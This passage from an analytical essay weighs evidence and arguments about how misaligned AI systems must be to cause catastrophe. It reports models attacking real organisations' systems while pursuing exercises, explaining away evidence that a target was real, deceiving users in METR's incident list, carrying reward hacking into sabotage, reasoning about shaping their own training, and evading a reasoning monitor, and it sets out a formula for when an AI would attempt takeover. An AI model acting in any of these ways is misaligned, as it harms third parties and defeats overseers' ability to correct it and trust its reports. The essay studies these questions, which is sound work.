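The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 may reflect a great improvement in alignment, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test may behave differently elsewhere, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate how often it would attack real people, because in 89% of its runs it stated,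 correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. The researchers still treat attacks in such runs as evidence of misalignment, because the attacks broke the limits of the task and because Mythos 5 had written that its targets were simulated when they were real.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September 2026. It covers four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but someone had configured the exercises wrongly and there was one. Four models gained access, in a total of seven runs.

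In July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that account in September and acknowledged that it had inferred too much about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. After a closer look, it attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

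Three of the models reached similar conduct by different routes:

- Mythos 5 disregarded strong evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic reran it from points in the original transcript with clearer evidence added, and its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, drew the wrong conclusion, later noticed its error and stopped.
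- Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

These differences matter for prevention, because a clearer statement of what is allowed would have helped with Opus 4.7 but might have done little about Mythos 5's habit of explaining evidence away. The research model also shows that one run can be misleading. It stopped attacking in the original run, but when Anthropic reran the transcript, the model kept attacking most of the time. Anyone who had seen only that first run would have classed it as a system that corrects itself.

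Anthropic found no attempt in the four incidents to hide evidence, coordinate with other AIs or pursue any goal beyond the assigned exercise, which is evidence against reading the incidents as early attempts to gain power. But biased reasoning can defeat oversight even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other safeguards would have caught it, including a monitor that blocks actions as they happen.

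Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found the first three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. Yet when Anthropic recreated the circumstances in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful act in about 80% of runs. The two figures are compatible because the search covered many kinds of runs, while the simulation covered only the kind of situation that had caused trouble. Like the invented cheat, Mythos 5 may be dangerous in circumstances that rarely come up.

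Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's recreations, but in only 1% and 0.3% of runs, respectively, in AISI's 100 exercises. Mythos 5's published rates include 21% in the original exercise, 60% in AISI's invented ones, about 80% in Anthropic's recreation, 100% in the replays with 16 clarifications and 12% after an explicit prohibition. These tests counted somewhat different acts, and the replays began with an attack already under way, which probably matters a good deal. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it was about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage. Both sides of the debate therefore need to name the situation when they quote a rate for "misaligned" conduct.

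### The 44 incidents that METR collected

The incidents described so far come from cybersecurity tests, where the task itself is to break into something. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has gathered a wider set. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what it was supposed to do) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases had elements of both. In five cases, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR believes that routine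 monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

The list is good evidence that such conduct occurs, including during ordinary work. It can't tell us how often, because nobody knows how many tasks the 44 came from. METR chose 18 of them from its own capability tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies supplied the last two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This might mean that Anthropic's models misbehave more, but it might equally mean that Anthropic publishes more. METR also left out tests designed to provoke misconduct, and warns that companies may have missed or withheld worse cases. (An Opus 4.7 grader ranked the severity of the incidents within each of METR's broad tiers, and Opus 4.7 was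 itself the offender in seven.)

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without any public notice, so the report is weaker evidence about anything they would prefer to conceal.

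### How training spreads bad conduct or confines it

A fault in one kind of task may come from training on another. The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for example declaring that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misconduct caused by narrow training.

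One of their control experiments suggests why this happens. They trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This copy did not show the broad misconduct. The code was identical, so the difference must lie in what the act implied about whoever was writing it. Writing insecure code fits a malicious character when it deceives the user, but not when it helps a teacher.

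Later work found that misconduct can also become confined to certain situations. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model that misbehaved mainly under a coding instruction. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model whose cheating on programming tasks led to wider misconduct, including sabotage. Safety training based on chat made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

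This pattern resembles the gap in AISI's replays, where Mythos 5 answered questions well but acted badly. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. They also suggest that training may have rewarded reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model finish. They had no access to the training process, so both ideas are guesses. Anthropic did have access, and its findings only partly support them. It found biased reasoning in training transcripts, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which is some evidence against the idea that training rewarded it. Anthropic found no definite root cause, but adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced the bias.

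*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published by the safety organisation Apollo Research in October 2026, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. By Christiano's definition such a model is aligned, because it is trying to do what its developers want. But Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The model might also be wrong about what its developers want, or they might change their minds, and training is how they would normally correct it. Measuring the rate of bad outcomes would not reveal this danger, because nothing goes wrong as long as the model is right about what its developers want.

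### Situations and powers that no test has covered

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. It added one after that situation caused trouble, and it thinks other gaps probably remain. AISI offers no evidence on whether its findings extend beyond cybersecurity exercises. Tests of a single agent also do not reveal how agents behave together, which became an issue in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident involving about 1,200 agents.

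Testing how a system would behave with greater power is harder than testing how it would behave in an unfamiliar situation. Every rate above comes from a model that could do only limited damage, and for three of the eight models in AISI's table the main reason for holding back was that the attack would be difficult. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The later Anthropic models break that trend, for reasons that are still unclear. The one-rogue-system argument depends on how a system would behave if it could really overpower the people in charge of it. Researchers can stage such an opportunity, but the most capable models are increasingly likely to recognise that it is staged, and offering a real one would be reckless.

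## Deciding how much misalignment is enough for catastrophe

In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project to finish an exercise. Nobody expects that fault, in that system, to end civilisation, but people disagree about what a fault of the same size would do in a far more powerful system. If small faults do only small harm even in powerful systems, the premise that a powerful misaligned system causes catastrophe is true only of badly misaligned systems, which may be rare. If a small fault in a powerful system is enough to cause catastrophe, the argument doesn't need to distinguish degrees of misalignment.

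"Total harm" needs a scale. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, observe that theorists usually compare an AI's results with the best possible ones, although an AI can fall well short of the best and still be useful. They propose two other reference points. Baseline value is what people would have if nobody deployed the AI. Orthogonal value is what they would have if the world took a course unrelated to human preferences, as if the benefits of past human work had vanished. One way to write the degree of catastrophe is:

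degree = (baseline − result) / (baseline − orthogonal)

Suppose the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. A robot that knocks over a vase might leave the world at 99.999, a degree of 0.00001. An AI that undid most of what civilisation has achieved might leave it at 20, a degree of 0.8. The dispute is about how steeply the degree rises as an AI's fault grows.

### Why partial alignment might not give partial safety

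Yudkowsky and Soares answer no in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another page of the companion to their book, but they think "partial alignment" is still likely to be catastrophic. They say that somebody who really understood AI could, in principle, design one with some tolerance for error. They don't think anybody understands it that well, because developers grow today's AIs by training rather than building them piece by piece.

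They also argue that an AI might act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a good outcome. AIs weak enough to study safely will differ in many critical ways from the first AIs powerful enough to make a failure irreversible, and researchers would have to handle all of those differences in advance. This argument does not depend on fast progress. In their book's central story, AIs not far beyond human ability cause the catastrophe.

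"95% nice" could describe an AI that behaves perfectly in 95 situations out of 100. The danger is then that the other five include a real chance to seize power, which is the situation researchers find hardest to stage. It could also describe an AI whose values are nearly right in every situation. In that case, Yudkowsky and Soares must also argue that nearly right values can produce a worthless world. Yudkowsky argued this in the essay *Value is Fragile*. As *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?* summarises it, a powerful AI whose designers forgot to specify boredom might create an endlessly repetitive future, and one whose designers forgot consciousness might create a meaningless one.

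### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this worry mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy, a stand-in goal that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value of the result is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximize only revenue plus engagement. The scores below are invented to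 fit these rules, and no score can be lower than zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Limit | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system does a lot of good at first, then starts to undo it. In the last step, it gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by 0.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles at a final state, every attribute its goal omits will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute the goal includes, so it would not yet have settled.

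A fall from 16 to 14.14 is not a catastrophe, but a second theorem gives conditions under which the loss becomes one. If pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, then maximizing the proxy eventually lowers true value below any given level.

The philosopher Sven Neth examines this theorem in *Against Proxy Optimization*, using an example with only two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the proxy is x alone. The AI ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If the world started at (3, 3), its value falls from 6 to about 4.25. But if it started at (2, 2), its value rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty can't fall below 0.

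The outcome in Neth's example depends heavily on the floor, which is how low beauty can fall. If beauty can fall to −10, the AI raises x to 4.32 and true value ends at about −5.7. If beauty can fall to −100, true value ends at about −95.7, although the AI gains less than 0.0001 on its own goal by going from −10 to −100. An AI that stopped once it had less than 0.01 left to gain would leave beauty at about −2.9 and true value at about 1.5. This is a bad result for people who started at 6, but far better than −95.7. The disaster therefore requires both something that can get extremely bad and an AI that keeps pursuing its goal when it has almost nothing left to gain.

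Neth also objects that the theorem excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. He suggests a weaker condition, that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. If this condition holds, complete optimization of the proxy leaves people worse off than they are now. The condition is plausible for many things people value, but being worse off than now could mean extinction or only the broken vase.

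The model also makes the strong assumptions that the goal completely ignores some attributes and never changes, that the AI eventually optimizes it as far as possible, and that nobody else interferes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing these assumptions can help. People gain if the AI leaves the omitted attributes as they were. They can also gain by revising the goal regularly, provided that the AI does not waste resources, change the world faster than they can react, or prevent the revisions. An AI that resists correction therefore removes one of the main protections against its own small faults.

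### Goals that leave nothing out

AIs that learn from huge amounts of human writing may not omit boredom or beauty from their goals. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) shows that a goal can still be disastrous when it omits nothing. In one of its examples, an AI controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, because then they crash. The AI agrees with people about three of the four outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1, so it crashes the trains.

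Their general result applies to any continuous set of human values over a bounded world, and to any test that requires an AI's values to be within a small tolerance of the human ones almost everywhere. Some goal will pass the test and still score the worst possible world highest, because it departs from human values only in a tiny region around that world. A powerful enough optimizer with that goal will end up in that region.

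This proves that a small average error does not guarantee safety. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove small errors usually lead to disaster. They call the goal with the spike unnatural and say that finding the probability of such goals would require knowing how often training produces them, which their model leaves out.

Statistical work on Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, suggests which errors matter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which huge ones are extremely rare, the law has a very weak effect. If huge errors are common enough compared with hugely good outcomes, a higher score tends to mean a worse result among the top-scoring options.

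It also matters where the errors fall. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives a case in which the measure is exact for very good and very bad options but has normally distributed errors for mediocre ones. As the required score rises, the average true value of the options that meet it approaches that of an option picked at random, because almost all of them are mediocre options that scored high by chance. Strong optimization is therefore useless in this case, but far from fatal.

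The harm a misaligned AI can do depends as much on its capability as on the error in its goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study AIs that maximize a fixed goal defined only by outcomes. They imagine a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. A superintelligent agent might reduce outages by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes. The looser limits would risk a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would do little harm, because it would get almost no code changes accepted.

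They prove that making such a goal safe for a very capable AI can take an impractical amount of information. Roughly, people would have to identify a safe outcome and then a huge number of alternatives, because any one outcome will probably be unattainable. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that under a mild condition, even a goal that carries very little information about what people want can leave them better off than having no AI, if something limits how hard the AI pursues it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise finds, across a wide range of simulated environments, that pursuing a flawed goal often helps up to a point and then does harm.

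The information theorem's weak point is its assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other or, in a second version, of any outcome outside a group of similar ones. Machine learning is useful because it generalizes from the cases it has seen to new ones, and the best-known argument for tolerating small faults starts from this ability to generalize.

### Why small faults might do small harm

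Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that human values form a region rather than a single point, because people would probably disagree about values even after long reflection. A future shaped by an AI with values in this region should be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other person. Around this region lies a larger one of values that incentives can keep in check, just as most evil people usually behave because it is in their interest. Grace expects this outer region to be smaller for very capable AIs. Predicting doom therefore requires showing that alignment will not be close enough, not just that it will be imperfect, and nobody knows how close it needs to be.

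Grace also doubts that the errors will be large. A child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, and a person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom. But AI systems trained on many photographs produce faces that almost always look normal. If an AI learned Grace's values as well as these systems learn faces, it might act on them better than Grace does.

The railway example exposes a gap in the comparison. A face generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest, however unusual. Grace recalls seeing a generated face made of neon green goo. A rare failure like that hardly matters when sampling faces at random, but it matters a great deal if the system scores the goo highest and is trying to maximize the score.

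Grace's partial answer is that useful AIs need not be maximizers. An AI could plan strategy for a supermarket chain without looking for every way to raise the chain's profits, and AI customers have a reason to prefer such an AI if maximizers cause expensive side effects. The AI's goals might also be short-term. Someone who only wants to win their current chess game has no reason to gather resources for playing better chess in the future.

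Grace accepts two limits to the argument. A system that only pretends to share its trainers' goals could have almost any values, so one could not expect its error to be small. And there may be some respects in which even a tiny error is catastrophic.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith concedes more to Yudkowsky and Soares than Grace does, but he still resists their conclusion. He accepts that optimizing the future very hard for slightly wrong long-term values would leave it roughly worthless. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue, rather than AIs that optimize the future in this way. To refuse, an AI has to judge an action rather than plan the whole future, and it can judge correctly for rather strange reasons. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough for real use even if it is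 open to tricks that would never fool a person.

AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 attack partly support this. An explicit ban usually stopped the model, although harming a real person had not deterred it. So a rule about actions can work on an AI that shows little sign of caring about the victim, but even occasional breaches would be too many in a system able to overthrow a government. Carlsmith admits that an AI with long-term aims might find a route to power that its scruples don't cover, and that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. He thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous", although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

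### Why an AI might prefer a compromise

Matthew Barnett's argument allows for larger differences in values, because it concerns what an AI would gain by acting on them. A paperclip maximizer that works for a wage can earn more as its skill grows. If it tried to take over the world instead, it might fail, and somebody might discover the plan early, especially if it needed many allies. War would also destroy wealth that trade would have preserved. Barnett thinks AIs would even have reason to protect the property of people who could not defend it, because newer models will eventually make today's AIs obsolete, and those older AIs would then benefit from a rule against robbing the old and weak.

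Critics answer that an AI can obey the law while it gathers power and wait until it can break the law safely. Several AIs might also agree to push humans aside and share what they take. And if human labour becomes almost worthless, people will have little to offer in trade, but the materials in their cities will still be valuable. Barnett replies that people could live on investments and pensions, as many retired people do, and that the weaker humans become, the less reason AIs have to attack them as a threat. This is a better answer to the worry that AIs will attack because they fear human resistance than to the worry that they will take human resources, as Yudkowsky and Soares's farmer takes eggs from a hen he does not fear.

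Two of Barnett's qualifications narrow the disagreement. Barnett makes a possible exception for an AI vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined, which is close to the kind of system Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. Barnett is also very worried about war between AIs, which could kill a great many people even if no AI set out to harm humanity.

The two sides can also count different outcomes as catastrophes. If AIs owned 99.99% of the universe and every human were many times richer than today, some would call it a catastrophe because people had lost nearly everything they might have had. By Cappelen and colleagues' definition, it would not be one as long as people could still make meaningful choices about their lives.

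### A yes-or-no line that moves

The best reason to keep a yes-or-no line is that an AI either attempts a takeover or doesn't, even if values differ by degrees. The load on a bridge also varies by degree, but engineers still need to know the load at which the bridge collapses.

Carlsmith lists what in an AI's motives bears on the decision: how content it is with its best peaceful option, how much it wants the power that a takeover would bring, how much it dislikes the means, and how much it dislikes failing. A simple formula combines these with its chance of success. All the values are by the AI's own lights:

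- N is the value of its best peaceful option.
- T is the value of a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means.
- F is the value of a failed attempt.
- p is its chance of success.

The AI prefers to attempt a takeover if pT + (1 − p)F is greater than N. If T is greater than F, this means p must be greater than (N − F) / (T − F). The table shows this calculation for an imaginary AI whose circumstances or aims change.

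| Circumstances | T | F | N | Chance of success it needs | Chance it has | Attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little access to computers or money | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% | 10% | No |
| Much more access | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% | 70% | Yes |
| Much more access, and failure would cost it more | 100 | −100 | 60 | 80% | 70% | No |
| Much more access, and a better peaceful option | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90% | 70% | No |
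| Much more access, and a strong dislike of the means | 50 | 0 | 60 | No chance is enough | 70% | No |

Between the first two rows, the AI becomes catastrophic because somebody has given it more access, even though its aims stay the same. We therefore can't say whether an AI is misaligned enough to be catastrophic without knowing how capable it is and what opportunities it has.

The formula also shows how Barnett and Yudkowsky can both be partly right. When the chance of success is low and failure would leave the AI much worse off, it will attempt a takeover only if it values success far more than its peaceful option, so moderate differences in values do no great harm. As p approaches 1, the misalignment needed for an attempt shrinks towards nothing. If success is certain, any T above N is enough. An AI that would get 99 out of 100 from a world run by humans would still take over for the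 last point, unless it objected to taking over as such.

Real AIs may not calculate whether a takeover is worth attempting, or may do so inconsistently. If an AI sometimes overestimates its chances and sometimes fails to consider its moral objections, then in some situations it might attempt a takeover on one occasion and not on the next. Running thousands of instances makes it more likely that at least one will try.

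An attempt to take power can also fail, and some AIs could cause a catastrophe without making one. An AI loyal to a blackmailer could help release a deadly virus without wanting power for itself, and a reckless AI in a laboratory could release one by disregarding a warning. How misaligned these systems must be to cause a catastrophe depends less on how much they want power than on what they can access, what their principals ask for and who checks their work.

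The amount of misalignment needed for catastrophe depends on the AI's circumstances. Better computer security raises this threshold by making a rebellion less likely to succeed, and a promise that people can be trusted to keep raises it by making the peaceful option more attractive to the AI. Connecting the AI to a bank, a weapons system or a virus laboratory can lower the threshold. So can another AI's rebellion, because an attempt that would be hopeless alone may be promising while the defenders are busy elsewhere. An AI that was below the threshold could therefore end up above it without being retrained.

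## Recalculating the chance that at least one system is bad enough

The claim that at least one of many AI systems will be misaligned is a disjunction, a claim of the form "A or B or C", which is true if any one part is true. Suppose there are n systems, each with the same chance p of being misaligned, and they go wrong independently, so that a fault in one makes a fault in another no more likely. All n are then sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case at least one is misaligned, so:

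chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 systems and p = 5%, the chance that all are aligned is about 36%, so the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 64%. The chance of at least one misaligned system is 23% with five systems and over 99% with 100. If this calculation is right, a world with many AIs will almost certainly contain a misaligned one, even if most developers are very careful.

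All the inputs to the calculations below, including the 20 systems and the 5%, are illustrative because nobody knows the real values. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out, alignment researchers lack data on how often such failures happen, the systems keep changing, and there is no manageable list of the ways they can fail. Theory doesn't provide the values either. Cross and colleagues note that if we assume training favours simple goals, the probability of any given goal can be as large or as small as we like, depending on the formal language in which we measure simplicity. The calculations can therefore show which assumptions matter most, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

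### Two meanings of "misaligned"

The value of p depends on what counts as misaligned. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of an AI that places slightly too much value on situations in which people drink green tea. By the usual definitions it is misaligned, because it has an undesirable goal. It would not be surprising if many AIs were misaligned to that degree, but nobody expects such a slight misalignment to cause a catastrophe.

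Thorstad argues that getting from misalignment to the disempowerment of humanity requires a much stronger sense of "misalignment", and he offers two. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI sees much less wrong with some ways of disempowering people than it should. In "rapid swamping", an AI cares so much about some other goal that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering people.

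Putting each sense into the formula, for 20 independent systems, gives very different results:

| What counts as misaligned | Illustrative p | Chance of at least one | What one such system means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault in its aims or conduct | 90% | Almost 100% | Usually something minor |
| A fault above the catastrophe threshold | 0.1% | 2% | Catastrophe, unless something stops it |

The one-rogue-system argument fails if it takes its probability from the first row and its harm from the second. This mistake is easy to make with real evidence because, as Großmann notes, OpenAI and METR use working definitions of misalignment that include unauthorised or deceptive conduct whether or not it causes harm. Rates measured this way belong in the first row. Grace suspects a similar mistake with the word "goal-directed", because the kind of goal-directedness that makes an AI commercially useful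 may not be the kind that implies a drive to control everything.

The faulty version of the argument leaves out the share of faulty systems whose faults are bad enough. In the table, this share is 0.1% divided by 90%, or one in 900. If it were one in ten, p would be 9% and the chance of at least one catastrophic system would be 85%. The argument can therefore still hold under a consistent definition, but anyone making it has to justify their estimate of this share. A long list of minor faults can't justify that estimate.

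Carlsmith avoids this mistake by estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. For one premise, he assumes that deployed AIs are already seeking power in serious ways and estimates how likely this misaligned power-seeking is to grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone, so an AI that overvalues green tea doesn't affect the estimate.

The size of this share is disputed. Thorstad thinks there is no good reason to believe that ordinary training errors will grow into such extreme faults. The best-known examples of these errors involve simple agents, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, while language models understand a great deal about morality. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the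 research. The refusal is good evidence that such a model understands what people would object to, but much weaker evidence of how it would act, because Mythos 5's answers in AISI's replays differed from what it did.

At the other extreme, Yudkowsky and Soares hold in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that even partial alignment is likely to be catastrophic. If they are right, the share is close to one, and the two meanings are nearly the same for the systems they worry about.

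The philosopher William MacAskill described current AIs as imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their colleague Rob Bensinger answers in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the main trouble is that AIs will find new and better options over time, rather than imperfection as such. They must therefore do roughly what people want even in cases that nobody anticipated. Bensinger imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general gets only one new soldier a day. The general's loyalty while he is too weak to rebel is little evidence of what he will do once he is strong enough.

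Bensinger's point is that p, the chance that a system is over the threshold, can rise as the systems gain more options, even if their aims stay the same. If p rises from 0.1% to 1% and then to 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 systems is over the threshold rises from 2% to 18% and then to 64%. MacAskill replied that none of this shows a takeover to be overwhelmingly likely, and mentioned that he had put the existential risk from AI at between 1% and 10%. His reply seems right on that point, because Bensinger gives a reason to expect p to rise, but no reason why it must rise nearly to 100%.

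### When the same flaw is in every system

AI systems might go wrong together for many reasons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) mentions that systems that share models, data or infrastructure may also share weaknesses.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that all 20 systems share a flaw, and that otherwise none of them has it. Each system still has a 5% chance of being bad, and the average number of bad systems is still one, but the chance that at least one is bad falls from 64% to 5%. When flaws are independent, a bad outcome usually means one or two bad systems alongside 18 or 19 sound ones, and the chance that all 20 are bad is about one in 10²⁶. When flaws are shared, a bad outcome is much less likely, but it leaves no sound systems.

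Dependence lowers the risk in the first example because one bad system is enough for disaster. It raises the risk when disaster requires every safeguard to fail, as in an example from Dung and Mai. In their example, ten safeguards each fail one time in ten. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the safeguards always fail together.

Most real cases probably lie between the extremes. If the 20 systems run on four trained models, five on each, and every system inherits its model's faults, there are only four independent chances of failure. The chance of at least one bad system is then 19%, and if one system is bad, so are the other four on the same model.

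Dependence can also raise the chance above 64%. Suppose that exactly one of 20 developers will be careless enough to release a bad system, and nobody knows which. Each system has a 5% chance of being bad, but one of them is certain to be. So if we know only that there are 20 systems with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one bad system could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

Uncertainty about p has a similar effect to a shared flaw. Imagine a forecaster who thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with p at 0.1%, or hard, with p at 9.9%. The chance of at least one bad system is 2% if alignment is easy and 88% if it is hard. The forecaster should average these two chances to get 45%, rather than put the average p of 5% into the formula.

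### Rare failures over many tasks

The more inputs a system receives, the less likely it is to be practically aligned in Carlsmith's sense. If a system has a bad episode once in a million tasks and does ten million tasks, it will have about ten bad episodes on average. The chance that it has none is less than one in 20,000, so it is almost certainly misaligned by Carlsmith's definition. But if each bad episode has only a one-in-10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 0.1%.

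Großmann argues that rare failures dominate at scale for three reasons, each of which corresponds to a number in this example. The first is repeated exposure. If the number of tasks rises from ten million to ten billion and nothing else changes, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 63%. The second is amplification. An AI that copies itself could spread one failure to many other systems, which would make each episode more dangerous. The third is change over time. Competition may favour AIs that perform well at the expense of alignment, which would make bad episodes more common.

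Großmann also considers the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough in practice. He agrees that many uses don't require perfect behaviour, but replies that rare failures can accumulate, spread and grow under competition. This shows that a failure rate of one in a million doesn't guarantee safety, but not that enough small failures must eventually produce a catastrophe. A million spreadsheet errors, for example, may only waste a lot of work.

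How the number of tasks affects the risk depends on what the one in 10,000 means. If it is a frequency, like how often a dropped match starts a forest fire, the risk grows with the number of tasks. But it might instead be the probability that episodes of this kind can ever become catastrophes. In that case, the risk can't exceed 0.01% however many tasks the system does, because there is a 99.99% chance that no number of episodes would cause a catastrophe.

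Frequent small failures also give people a chance to fix the fault before it causes a catastrophe. If they fix it after 100 failures, the chance that one of those failures is catastrophic is only about 1%, even if the system was due to do ten billion tasks. This is the best argument for approximate alignment, but it works only if the small failures resemble the large one. An AI that behaves well until it has a real chance to seize power gives no such warning.

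Testing alone can't settle the matter. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends requiring stronger evidence for a safety claim the worse the outcome it rules out. That standard is hard to meet for rare events. To be 95% confident that a system misbehaves less than once in a million tasks, researchers would need about three million independent test runs without a failure. For a rate of one in ten billion, the combined rate of catastrophe in the example, they would need about 30 billion.

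### When one bad system is not enough

A single bad system may be unable to cause a catastrophe without help. With 20 independent systems and p = 5%, the chance that none is bad is 36%, the chance that exactly one is bad is 38%, and the chance that two or more are bad is 26%. The chance that three or more are bad is 8%.

These figures fall quickly only because the flaws are independent. The table compares them with the two kinds of shared flaw described above.

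| Bad systems needed | Independent flaws | Four models, five systems on each | One flaw in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 19% | 5% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% | 5% |
| 3 | 8% | 19% | 5% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 1.4% | 5% |

Shared flaws make a catastrophe less likely if one bad system is enough to cause it, but more likely if it takes six. People who are reassured by the belief that no AI could cause a catastrophe alone should therefore worry more about shared flaws than people who fear a single rogue AI.

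The table gives the chance that enough bad systems exist, which is higher than the chance that they act together. Two AIs with unrelated faults, such as one that flatters and one that cheats, may have no reason to cooperate and may not know about each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also cautions that AI instances running in parallel may coordinate unreliably.

### Combinations of systems below the threshold

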